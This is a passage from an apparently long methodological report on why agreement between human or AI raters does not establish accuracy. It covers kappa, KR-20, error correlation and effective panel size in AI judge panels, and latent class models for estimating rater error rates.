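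On the posts that might be offensive, the workers disagreed with one another 31.7% of the time and with themselves 25.6% of the time. Each worker's own inconsistency therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the disagreement between workers, and lasting differences between them account for the rest, about six percentage points. These shares probably don't apply to ordinary posts, because the researchers had picked posts that divide people. Some workers may also have changed their views during the two weeks, in which case the differences between workers on any one day were larger than six points.

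## Why agreement between raters is not accuracy

On an item with a single right answer, two raters who differ can't both be right, any more than one rater who changes a verdict. Many projects therefore report how often their raters agree. This needs no answer key, and readers tend to take a high figure as evidence that the labels are right. For yes/no items, the exact relation is

disagreement rate = A's error rate + B's error rate − 2 × share of items that both get wrong

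Raters A and B disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. Their disagreement rate is the sum of their error rates minus twice the rate at which both are wrong, because the sum counts those shared errors twice and the raters agree on them. In the base case of the running example, A is wrong on 14% of answers, B on 12% and both on 2.8%, so they disagree on 14 + 12 − 5.6 = 20.4%. In the shared-miss case, both are wrong on 5.4%, so they disagree on only 15.2%.

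A project can count the disagreements, but in the votes an item that both raters got wrong looks the same as one that both got right. The last term is therefore unknown, and it can matter more than everything else in the formula. Suppose two raters agree on 90% of items:

| Raters' mistakes | Items both get wrong | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same item | 0% | 5% |
| Independent, equally accurate raters | 0.3% | 5.3% |
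| Shared on 10% of items | 10% | 15% |
| Shared on every item they agree on | 90% | 95% |

The last row would require two people to misunderstand the task in the same way, but 15% is quite possible. A guideline that leaves out one common type of flaw could be enough to cause it.

Adding raters doesn't make it possible to calculate error rates from disagreement rates alone. Each new pair of raters adds one disagreement rate, but also one unknown, the share of items both raters get wrong. Each rater's own error rate is unknown too. Three raters therefore give three disagreement rates and six unknowns, and ten raters give 45 disagreement rates and 55 unknowns. Statistical models that infer error rates from votes have to add an assumption, usually that raters make errors independently.

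When items have more than two possible answers, two raters who are both wrong may choose different answers, so some of their shared errors show up as disagreement. This happens less often when one wrong answer is especially tempting. In the audit of MMStar described earlier, when two AI models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about two-thirds of the time.

### Correcting for chance

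Raw agreement can be high simply because most items get the same verdict. Somebody who accepts every answer without reading it agrees with A on 78% of them. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each gave verdicts at random in their usual proportions. A flags 22% of answers and B flags 16%, so their chance agreement is 0.22 × 0.16 + 0.78 × 0.84 = 69%. In the base case they agree on 79.6% of answers, which gives a kappa of 0.34. In the shared-miss case they agree on 84.8%, and kappa rises to 0.51.

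Neither rater is more accurate in the shared-miss case. But under a common set of labels for ranges of agreement scores, which *Beyond fabrication* (2026) uses in a study of misattributed numbers in papers by AI agents, 0.34 is "fair" and 0.51 is "moderate". A project whose score rose from 0.34 to 0.51 in this way would probably report an improvement.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, where expected disagreement is calculated from all raters' pooled labels. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. Here it gives the same values as kappa, 0.34 and 0.51.

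Both statistics correct for the agreement that comes from using some labels much more often than others, but they don't compare the labels with the truth. If two raters accept every answer that cites a source and flag the rest, their kappa is 1, no matter how many of the citations are fake.

A low kappa doesn't prove that raters are inaccurate either. Suppose A and B keep their miss and false-alarm rates, with independent mistakes, while the share of flawed answers changes:

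| Flawed share | Agreement | Kappa | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 0.17 | 91% |
| 20% | 80% | 0.34 | 87% |
| 50% | 70% | 0.35 | 79% |

Kappa can be low even when raters are almost always right. When flaws are rare, nearly all agreement counts as chance agreement. That leaves little room for agreement above chance, and a few false alarms use up most of it. If 2% of answers are flawed, two raters who each miss 10% of the flaws and wrongly flag 2% of the sound answers would each be right on 98% of answers. Their kappa would be 0.42, lower than that of A and B in the shared-miss case.

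*Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) reports low alpha despite moderate to high percentage agreement in labels for errors in medical text, both among the first annotators and among the later adjudicators. It attributes this partly to very unequal class sizes. It concludes that the adjudicators' verdicts are another view of the data, not the definitive truth. That seems right because adjudicators who judged the same text sometimes disagreed, though low alpha alone wouldn't justify the conclusion.

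### Coefficients that mostly describe the answers

Some reliability coefficients need only one scorer, which makes them tempting when a project has no second rater. The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, comes from educational testing. It applies when a scorer marks each answer against a checklist of K points:

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × [1 − (sum of p(1 − p) over the points) / variance of the total scores]

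Here p is the share of answers that meet a given point. KR-20 is high when answers that meet one point tend to meet the others too.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) tested whether KR-20, a measure of internal consistency, gives any information about the scorer. An AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu constructed the answers, so the right verdict on every point was known. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the judge was wrong on 4.7% of points, but its KR-20 was 0.522, almost the same as the 0.523 for the error-free verdicts.

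In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality. If the answers are all about equally good, their totals barely vary, and KR-20 is near zero even if the scorer makes no mistakes. The formula doesn't depend on who did the scoring, so a project that computed KR-20 from one person's marks would have the same problem.

The near tie between 0.522 and 0.523 was partly luck. If the judge had made mistakes independently at the same error rates, KR-20 would have fallen to about 0.47. The judge's actual mistakes clustered within answers and questions, which raised the coefficient again. Correlated mistakes can make ratings seem more reliable than they are, as they can with two raters.

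When a project knows the correct verdicts, Zhu recommends reporting a coefficient alongside the value it would have if every verdict on the same answers were correct. Without that comparison, a team may blame the scorer for a low coefficient. Zhu cites a paper that treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge, although reliability also depends on how varied the samples are.

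### An upper limit on accuracy

Agreement does put a limit on accuracy if the raters' successes are positively correlated. This means that A is at least as likely to be right on the items B gets right as on items in general. The argument has three steps:

1. The share of items that both get right is at least A's accuracy × B's accuracy.
2. Raters who are both right agree, so their agreement rate is at least as high as that share.
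3. Therefore A's accuracy × B's accuracy ≤ agreement rate.

If A and B are equally accurate, their accuracy is at most the square root of their agreement. In the running example, this limit is √0.796 = 89% in the base case and √0.848 = 92% in the shared-miss case. Their true average accuracy is 87% in both cases, so the limit holds but is further above the true figure when A and B make more of the same mistakes.

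Xu, Walder and Xu (2023), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, prove that the average accuracy of any number of raters can't exceed the square root of their average agreement, taken over all pairs, including each rater paired with themselves. In practice they leave out the self-pairs, which lowers the limit. This makes little difference when there are many raters, but with few raters the limit can be too low. If one of two raters is always right and the other is right 60% of the time, they agree on 60% of items. Without self-pairs, the limit is the square root of 60%, or about 77%, but their average accuracy is 80%. Including the self-pairs raises the limit to 89%.

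The product in step 3 is more useful when raters differ in skill. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) found in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* that human annotators' scores were consistent with domain experts' scores about 70% of the time. If that is the share of matching verdicts and the experts were right 95% of the time, the annotators were right at most 0.70 / 0.95 = 74% of the time. If the experts were right only 80% of the time, that limit rises to 0.70 / 0.80 = 88%.

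On yes/no items, the same assumption also means that both raters are wrong together at least as often as chance predicts. If the two raters are equally accurate and do better than guessing, the slip formula from the previous section then gives their minimum error rate. At 90% agreement this is 5.3%, compared with 5.1% from the square root and 5% from halving the disagreement rate. All three figures are minimums, and the assumption allows any error rate from 5.3% to just under 50%.

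Xu and colleagues tested the assumption on people. Ten workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, looked at 100 generated images and named the most common colour among 20 to 40 objects. They also named the most common shape in another 100 images. The workers were right about colour 83.6% of the time, and 85.0% of the time when another worker was also right. For shape, the figures were 54.2% and 58.6%.

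The assumption can fail if raters have different specialities. In the earlier example of two raters who look for different kinds of flaw, each finds 60% of the 200 flaws, but they agree on only 34% of the flawed answers. The square root of 34% is 58%, slightly below their true accuracy of 60% on those answers.

Xu and colleagues also argue that some language models beat the average annotator on standard datasets. This argument needs a second assumption, that when the annotators' combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat that mistake. The assumption could fail if the model was trained on similar annotators' labels and learned their mistakes. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because its models learned to detect objects in generated images and had no annotators' mistakes to copy.

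### Why raters make the same mistakes

Raters can make the same mistakes without communicating, for example because they follow the same guide. In *Beyond fabrication*, the second annotator was a co-author who first read a written guide with three worked examples. The first annotator was in the room but didn't comment on any claim. Agreement under these conditions shows that a second person can follow the guide, but if the guide is wrong about some kind of claim, both annotators will get those claims wrong. The study also reports its results on only the claims where the two agreed, which removes mistakes only one annotator made but keeps those that come from the guide.

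Training has a similar effect. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on product labels for online shops, had two experts label the same audit sample. It notes that both know the same field and use the same set of categories, and says an outsider might not agree with them as closely.

Raters may also rely on the same surface cues. Yang and colleagues list a response's length, its position on the screen and knowledge of which model wrote it, and suggest that people who use the same interface can drift in the same direction. They argue this for human raters but don't measure it. The experiment by Wen and colleagues gives a more direct example, in which students relied on a few simple tests.

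Finally, some items are hard for everybody. In the colour task, a careful person could easily misjudge an image with 15 blue objects and 14 red ones.

### The effective number of raters

To measure how far two raters err together, mark each item as right or wrong for each rater and compute the ordinary correlation between the two lists:

error correlation = (share both get wrong − eA × eB) / √[eA(1 − eA) × eB(1 − eB)]

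where eA and eB are the two error rates. For A and B it is 0.10 in the base case and 0.33 in the shared-miss case. It isn't zero in the base case because both raters err more often on flawed answers than on sound ones, which makes flawed answers the "hard" items. Among the 200 flawed answers alone, the correlation is zero in the base case and 0.58 in the shared-miss case.

The effective number of raters converts the correlation into a panel size:

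effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

The formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. When n independent raters of similar accuracy judge an item, the variance of their average verdict is inversely proportional to n. If their errors are correlated, the variance is larger by the factor in the denominator. The effective number of raters is the size of an independent panel whose average would have the same variance.

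| Average error correlation | 3 raters | 10 raters | 100 raters | No limit on raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | Unlimited |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With a correlation of 0.4, the seven extra raters in a panel of ten add about half a rater's worth of information.

The effective number doesn't measure how accurate the panel's majority vote is. For A, B and C together, it falls only from 2.7 raters in the base case to 2.4 in the shared-miss case, but the share of flaws that their majority vote misses rises from 21% to 29%. C alone misses only 20%, so in the shared-miss case a project that only wanted to find flaws would do better to use C alone.

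### Measurements on panels of AI judges

Researchers have measured error correlation most thoroughly on AI models that judge other models' outputs. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested how well nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence implies another. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority.

On the main dataset, the average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. On two other datasets, they were equivalent to 2.4 and 2.5. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the main dataset's 1,000 items, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). Kohli estimates that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%.

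The nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges had made their errors independently, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Differences in item difficulty, measured by how much the human labellers disagreed, explained only a small part of the shortfall in the majority's accuracy.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two responses. Their main panel consisted of five open-weight models (models that anyone can download), each with two styles of prompt, which makes ten judges. With an average correlation of 0.21, they were worth 3.5. On 400 pairs that they also gave to newer commercial models, the results were:

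| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number | Majority vote right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 10 | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Six commercial and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

The panel with the lowest effective number had the most accurate majority, because its individual members were right 92% of the time. The open-weight panel's 60% accuracy counts ties as wrong. Independence helps only when judges are fairly accurate. The three commercial judges made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

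Part of such a correlation can come from errors in the answer key. If a reference label is wrong, all the judges who get the item right are marked wrong together. Suppose 4% of the labels on yes/no items are wrong and each judge is marked wrong on 8% of items. The judges' measured error correlation would be about 0.43 even if their real errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the reference labels at random and found that the correlation in their main panel hardly changed. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few wrong labels made little difference. The same test on the three commercial judges would have been more informative.

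Ignoring correlation also makes comparisons between systems look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 pairs and tested whether the judges preferred one set of responses. In one category, they found a significant difference in 79% of the samples when they counted all 1,000 votes as separate observations, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once. A project with several human raters per item should likewise treat each item as one observation, however many votes it receives.

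A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single rater. In the trial of three AI raters from *HALLMARK*, described in the first section, the best rater was right on 87% of the citations and the majority on 72%. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.24. The majority was right on only a third of the real papers that the benchmark had originally mislabelled, so using this vote to set the original labels would have repeated most of the mistakes.

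AI judges with different designs can also make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with models that only return probabilities for a fixed list of answers. When Jev, a model of the second kind, was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. On graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch note that this could result from noisy labels or from a scoring convention that the AI judges share and the human raters don't.

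In *SynthAVE*, a panel of 21 AI judges checked product labels, and an expert who reviewed 100 of its unanimous verdicts overturned none. The true error rate could still be as high as 3.7%, and if the expert could see the panel's verdicts, that may have made them less likely to disagree. Still, the gap from Kohli's 9.1% is large, and the kind of task probably explains some of it. A product's attributes are usually a matter of fact, whereas readers often disagree about what a sentence implies.

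### Whether human panels behave the same way

The formulas apply to people as much as to models, but the numbers may differ. In a rough comparison, Kohli drew ten human labels per item from the 100 available. Ten people were equivalent to 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 independent raters on the three datasets, about twice the figures for the nine AI judges. The human figures correspond to error correlations of 0.08 to 0.16.

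That calculation makes the human raters look more accurate in two ways. Kohli drew the labels at random from each item's overall split, ignoring who had given them, so the correlation reflects only that some items divide people more than others. It misses any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes. Kohli also treated the majority of the 100 as correct, so an error that most people make doesn't count as an error. The AI judges were scored against a human majority that didn't include their own labels.

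The image tasks of Xu and colleagues avoid the second problem because the images had known answers. If we treat the ten workers as equally accurate, the results imply error correlations of about 0.09 for colour and 0.10 for shape, so the ten workers gave about as much information as 5.7 and 5.4 independent workers, respectively. These estimates are rough because each task had only 100 images. The workers were strangers counting simple objects, and raters who have gone through the same training and follow the same long guideline may well share more errors.

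Other evidence suggests that people's verdicts are less alike than those of AI judges. Rao and Callison-Burch measured how closely each human rater agreed with the average of the other raters on six sets of graded items. On five of the six, this agreement was lower than the average agreement between two AI judges. But people can agree less because they make more random slips, and their other errors may still not be independent. The NASA inspections described earlier show that experienced people do overlook the same defects, since estimates that assumed all defects were equally easy to see usually came out too low.

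The AI results suggest that human raters may also make correlated errors, but the size of the correlation can't be assumed to be the same. Ten human raters probably give more information than ten AI judges of similar accuracy, but less than ten people whose errors are independent. Each project would have to measure the correlation among its own raters' errors.

### Finding shared errors

The most direct way to measure shared mistakes is to give several raters the same gold items and count how often they fail together. For each pair of raters, the project multiplies their miss rates to get the share of flawed items both would miss by chance, then compares it with the share both actually missed. It does the same for false alarms on sound items. Keeping the two kinds separate matters because pooling them produced a correlation of 0.10 in the base case, even though mistakes were independent within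 each kind.

If A and B judge 40 flawed gold items and their misses are independent, both will miss about 4.8 of the same items on average. In the shared-miss case, both would miss about 10, while independent raters would both miss 10 or more only about 2% of the time. With 20 items, the expected counts are 2.4 and 5, and independent raters would both miss 5 or more about 8% of the time. A few dozen flawed items can reveal a strong overlap but not measure it precisely. Testing more accurate raters takes more items, because they miss fewer of them. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted labels to choose between ways of combining their judges' votes.

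The gold items must include hard ones, because items that everyone gets right can't reveal shared errors. An expert should also do a blind recheck of any gold item that several good raters got wrong, because a wrong gold label produces the same disagreement as an error the raters share.

Kohli suggests caution whenever the effective number is less than half the number of judges. That rule is of little use for the small panels common in human rating. With two raters, the effective number can't fall below half even if they make identical mistakes, and with three, it does so only if their average correlation is above 0.5.

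A project can also add a rater who works differently and compare the agreement between pairs. In the shared-miss case, A and B agree on 84.8% of answers, A and C on 78.0%, and B and C on 80.0%. A and B may agree more often because they are better than C or because they make the same mistakes, and the project needs gold items or an expert to find out which. If it ranked raters only by agreement, it would put C last, although C finds more flaws than A or B.

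The new rater has to differ in a way that affects the judging. Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same error correlation among commercial judges whether they came from one company or several. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each model family, the effective number of judges fell from 2.2 to 1.9. By analogy, hiring from a second agency may change little if its staff receive the same guideline and check answers in the same way. Different training or different evidence helps, as with a second expert panel.

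## Estimating each rater's error rate from the votes alone

Disagreement rates don't measure how often raters are wrong together. A project can calculate this from the raters' separate error rates if it assumes conditional independence, meaning that raters err independently of one another given whether an item is flawed. With enough raters, the votes then determine each rater's miss and false-alarm rates and the share of items that are flawed, without gold items or experts.

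The usual tool is a latent class model. It assumes that every answer belongs to one of two hidden ("latent") classes, flawed or sound, and that each rater flags a fixed share of the answers in each class. Fitting the model means finding the share of flawed answers and the rater error rates that best reproduce the observed votes.

### Counting what the votes can determine

Each additional rater doubles the number of possible vote patterns but adds only two unknowns, a miss rate and a false-alarm rate. With J raters there are 2^J − 1 independent pattern frequencies (the last follows from the total) and 2J + 1 unknowns.

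| Votes collected | Free frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, one batch | 3 | 5 |
| Three raters, one batch | 7 | 7 |
| Four raters, one batch | 15 | 9 |
| Two raters, two batches with different flawed shares | 6 | 6 |

A single batch therefore needs at least three raters. Three raters leave no spare frequencies for checking the assumptions, while four leave six.

The last row is the solution from Hui and Walter (1980), *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*. They showed that two tests are enough if researchers apply both to two populations with different rates of the disease. Suppose A and B judge a second batch in which half of the answers are flawed, with the same error rates as before. A's flag rate rises from 22% to 40%, and B's from 16% to 32.5%. Since only the flawed share has changed, each rater's rise is proportional to their separation, which is the hit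 rate (the fraction of flawed answers that the rater flags) minus the false-alarm rate. B's separation must therefore be 16.5 / 18 = 92% of A's. The remaining information comes from the number of answers that both raters flag in each batch.

According to *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005), the method assumes that the tests have the same accuracy in every population. Human raters may well violate this assumption, because people tend to miss more flaws when flaws are rare. Suppose A and B both shift their thresholds as the signal detection account predicts, so that A misses 30% of flaws in the original batch and 10% in the new one. The method would then estimate A's miss rate as 17% in both batches, and the flawed shares as about 14% and 68% instead of the true 20% and 50%.

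Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, discusses 411 American trials for burglary or car theft in the 1950s for which researchers had both the judge's and the jury's verdict. Gastwirth and Sinclair treated the two crimes as Hui and Walter's two populations and assumed that error rates were the same for both. They estimated that juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants and judges 1%. They also estimated that judges never convicted an innocent person, but the standard error was 40 percentage points, so the data hardly restrict the true rate. Estimates can be this imprecise even when there are as many frequencies as unknowns. Spencer also doubts that the error rates were constant, since some cases have stronger evidence than others.

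### The Dawid–Skene procedure

With three or more raters, the most common way to fit a latent class model is Dawid and Skene's procedure, which uses the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm to alternate between estimating the labels and estimating the raters' error rates. A project can run it as follows.

1. Give every answer a provisional label by majority vote.
2. Treat those labels as correct, and work out the flawed share and each rater's miss and false-alarm rates.
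3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each answer is flawed, given who flagged it and who accepted it.
4. Estimate the rates again, counting an answer with a 10% chance of being flawed as a tenth of a flawed answer and nine-tenths of a sound one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 is an application of Bayes' theorem. The odds that an answer is flawed are

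flawed share / sound share × (hit rate / false-alarm rate, for each rater who flagged it) × (miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate), for each rater who accepted it)

Multiplying the raters' factors together assumes conditional independence.

In the base case of the running example, at least two of the three raters flag about 173 of the 1,000 answers, so the starting flawed share is 17.3%. If only C flags an answer, its provisional label is "sound". After the first estimate of the error rates, its chance of being flawed is 10%, compared with 7% for an answer that only A flags, mainly because C seems to miss fewer flaws. The estimates develop like this:

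| | Flawed share | A's miss rate | B's miss rate | C's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the majority vote | 17.3% | 19% | 30% | 12% |
| After one re-weighting | 17.2% | 23% | 34% | 15% |
| After two | 17.5% | 25% | 35% | 16% |
| When the numbers settle | 20% | 30% | 40% | 20% |

The majority vote makes all three raters look more accurate than they are, because each of them helped decide it. Later rounds gradually remove this advantage, and Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as "slow but sure". It also works with more than two possible labels, using a table for each rater that shows how often they choose each label for each true label.

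Swapping the names of the two classes in the settled solution gives another solution that fits the votes equally well. In it, 80% of the answers are flawed, A misses 90% of flaws and wrongly flags 70% of sound answers, and B and C are similarly bad.

Only information from outside the votes can show which solution is right. Researchers usually assume that every rater does better than chance, with a hit rate higher than the false-alarm rate. Starting from the majority vote has much the same effect, since it relies on most raters usually being right. Either choice would lead to the wrong solution if most of the raters had misread the instructions and flagged the good answers. A few items with known answers would be enough to identify the right one.

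### The running example by covariances

For three raters, a short calculation gives the same answer as the algorithm and shows what happens when raters share mistakes. The covariance of two raters' flags is the share of answers that both flag minus the product of their flag rates. If the raters' mistakes are independent within each class, their flags go together only because both respond to the truth, and

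covariance = flawed share × sound share × first rater's separation × second rater's separation

In the base case, A and B both flag 8.8% of answers, so their covariance is 0.088 − 0.22 × 0.16 = 0.0528. For A and C it is 0.0672, and for B and C 0.0616. Multiplying the two covariances that involve A and dividing by the one that doesn't removes B's and C's separations:

A's separation² = (0.0528 × 0.0672 / 0.0616) / (flawed share × sound share)

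If 20% of the answers are known to be flawed, the denominator is 0.16 and A's separation is 0.60. The same calculation gives 0.55 for B and 0.70 for C, and all three estimates are correct. A rater's flag rate equals their false-alarm rate plus the flawed share times their separation. A's false-alarm rate is therefore 0.22 − 0.2 × 0.60 = 10%, and A's miss rate is 30%.

In the shared-miss case, the only input that changes is the share of answers that both A and B flag, which rises to 11.4% and increases their covariance to 0.0788. The calculated separations become 0.73 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.57 for C, so C ranks last despite being the best rater. The calculation counts the extra agreement between A and B as skill, which makes C's lower agreement with them look like a lack of skill.

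If the project doesn't know the flawed share, it can estimate that too, from how often all three raters flag the same answer. The result is no better:

| Shared-miss case | Truth | Estimate, flawed share known | Estimate, flawed share unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed share | 20% | 20% | 14% |
| A's miss rate | 30% | 19% | 6% |
| B's miss rate | 40% | 30% | 18% |
| C's miss rate | 20% | 30% | 20% |
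| A's false-alarm rate | 10% | 7% | 10% |
| B's false-alarm rate | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| C's false-alarm rate | 10% | 13% | 15% |

In the last column, the model has placed about 57 flawed answers in the sound class, mostly ones that A and B both accepted. C correctly flags 45 of them, but the model counts those flags as false alarms. The model still reproduces all eight vote patterns exactly, as it would with three independent raters, so no test of how well it fits could reveal the problem.

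### Comparisons with known truth

Spencer explains why such estimates tend to make raters look more accurate than they are. The model finds the two groups of answers that best account for the votes, but these may not be the flawed and the sound answers. In a criminal trial, for example, the groups might be defendants with strong and weak evidence against them, rather than the guilty and the innocent. Building on a result by Uebersax, Spencer shows that if the votes depend only on the hidden group, and the raters do better than chance at identifying it, the model can't overstate anyone's miss or false-alarm rate. C is an exception in the example because C's votes also depend on flaws within the group that the model classifies as sound.

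Spencer reports two studies in which researchers fitted a latent class model and also had the true answers. In one, 666 people had three tests for hearing loss and a reliable diagnosis. In the other, 954 University of Maryland graduates answered three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a poor grade, and the researchers checked the answers against the registrar's records.

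| | Miss rate, truth | Miss rate, model | False-alarm rate, truth | False-alarm rate, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing test 1 | 34% | 16% | 40% | 13% |
| Hearing test 2 | 38% | 24% | 36% | 13% |
| Hearing test 3 | 25% | 10% | 54% | 31% |
| Ever received a D or F? | 26% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Ever received a failing grade? | 59% | 45% | 2% | 1% |
| What was your worst grade? | 25% | 1% | 3% | 3% |

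The survey is a clear case of shared misses. About a quarter of the graduates with a D or an F on record denied it when asked directly. Someone who is hiding or has forgotten a bad grade will probably deny it however the question is worded, so the three answers agree and the model counts that person among those who never had one.

In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated results for four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. They fitted a model that assumed the tests' errors were independent, using 504 combinations of test accuracy, number of patients and other conditions. The model overestimated the hit rates of the two related tests by a median of 9 percentage points, and by about 40 in the worst cases. Its 95% intervals for those hit rates contained the true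 value only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 patients, this fell to about 5%, because a larger sample narrows the interval without moving it closer to the true value.

Even so, assuming independence can be better than assuming that one rater is always right. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated five imperfect tests, four of them similar to one another. When they treated the fifth as perfect, the intervals for the other tests' false-alarm rates never contained the true values. A model that allowed all five to be wrong but assumed independence usually did much better. It did worst on the fifth test's false-alarm rate. When the other four tests tended to miss the same cases, its intervals for that rate contained the true value only 8% of the time. As with rater C, the model overstated the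 false alarms of the test that differed from the rest.

### Looking for shared mistakes in the votes

With four or more raters, a project can use the spare frequencies to check whether the model fits. A common method is to compare the observed agreement between each pair of raters with the agreement the fitted model predicts, then conclude that any pair with a large gap makes the same mistakes.

Okkaoglu and colleagues found that this usually points to the wrong pair. Across their simulations, three such checks identified the two related tests only 10–12% of the time and pointed to the two unrelated tests 50–65% of the time. As in the running example, the related tests agree most often, so the fitting procedure raises their estimated accuracy until the model explains that agreement. A gap between observed and predicted agreement then appears in another pair. In one scenario, every test was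 right 90% of the time. The related tests agreed on 87% of patients and the fitted model predicted 86%, but the unrelated tests agreed on 82% and the model predicted 79%.

The checks worked in some settings where the two unrelated tests were much more accurate than the related ones, because the unrelated pair then agreed with each other most. By analogy, a project could add two experts to a panel of weaker raters, but it would need to know beforehand that the experts' mistakes were independent.

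Checks of the model's overall fit were more useful. They found a problem in 65–74% of the simulated datasets, and more often in large ones. A poor fit is therefore a good reason to distrust the estimates, while a good fit is only limited reassurance. A poor fit also doesn't show which raters are responsible.

A model that fits the votes better may still be wrong about how the raters make mistakes. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that a wrong assumption about which tests err together can bias all the estimates. With only a few tests, there may not be enough data to distinguish between models that make different assumptions. Keddie and colleagues had a similar problem when they reanalysed five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, on 320 patients in Thailand. They compared three models in which the four blood tests shared misses,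 false alarms or both. The models predicted the data about equally well, with a slight advantage for the one that allowed both, but their estimates of the hit rate of the fifth test, a laboratory culture, were 60%, 74% and 67% respectively.

Pepe and Janes derived formulas for the three-test case in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (2005) and found that the estimates have no basis when independence fails. They cautioned against using the approach in practice. In the published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they say instead that researchers must carefully justify their assumptions about dependence, partly from knowledge of how the tests work. For human raters, this would mean knowing who trained together, which guideline they followed and what evidence they could see.

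### Models that allow shared mistakes

Researchers can relax the independence assumption by adding terms for pairs of raters who may err together. One way to express such a term is as an odds ratio within a class:

odds ratio = (both flag × neither flags) / (only the first flags × only the second flags)

For A and B on the 200 flawed answers, the odds ratio is (84 × 24) / (56 × 36) = 1 in the base case, which means their votes are independent, and (110 × 50) / (30 × 10) ≈ 18 in the shared-miss case. A log-linear model includes the logarithm of this ratio as an extra unknown. With three raters, the model then has eight unknowns but only seven frequencies to estimate them from, so it needs a fourth rater or outside information to allow for misses that A and B share.

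Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, tested these models on simulated data based on studies of HIV, tuberculosis and other infections. When they specified which pairs of tests were related, the model had much less bias than the independence model. With 2,000 patients in the tuberculosis setting, it still overestimated the hit rates of two tests by about 7 points on average, even though it had the same form as the process that generated the data. With 5,000 patients its bias was smaller, while the independence model's bias hardly changed.

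They also tried including every pair, with a statistical penalty that pulls unnecessary terms towards zero. When tests shared misses but no false alarms, this worked about as well as knowing the right pairs. But when four of five tests shared both, only 78% of the fits reached a stable solution. Five tests have ten pairs, so allowing for both kinds of shared mistake adds 20 unknowns to the usual 11. The total of 31 equals the number of free frequencies, which probably explains much of the trouble.

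Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for shared mistakes even when researchers are unsure whether there are any. In their simulations, allowing for shared misses when none existed barely reduced precision. But they had specified in advance which four tests might be related and assumed that the relation was equally strong for all of them. Researchers could follow the recommendation if they already know how their raters are grouped, for example because two agencies trained them, but if they have to infer the groups from the votes, they face the difficulty that Albert and Dodd described.

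According to a summary from America's NIH, Albert and Dodd later found that having a gold standard for even a small percentage of patients made the estimates insensitive to the assumed pattern of dependence. For AI evaluation, this suggests having experts judge a random sample of the answers and fitting the model to the experts' labels and the raters' votes together, provided that the experts don't share the raters' mistakes.

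### When the mistakes may be related in any way

A project can't learn anything about the share of flawed answers from its raters' votes unless it assumes something about how the raters err. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves this for panels of AI judges, but the argument applies equally to people. Whatever the votes are, every pattern of votes could be equally common among flawed and sound answers. The votes would then be unrelated to whether an answer is flawed, so any flawed share from 0% to 100% would be compatible with them.

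Assuming that flawed answers get at least as many flags as sound ones doesn't help, because the two numbers could be equal. Chen and colleagues also consider methods that always return a single confidence interval that contains the true flawed share 95% of the time, however the raters' mistakes are related. They show that this interval must run from 0% to 100% in at least 90% of samples.

Calibration from outside the votes, such as gold items, makes narrower limits possible. If a rater's hit rate is at least H and their false-alarm rate is at most F, then

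(flag rate − F) / (1 − F) ≤ flawed share ≤ flag rate / H

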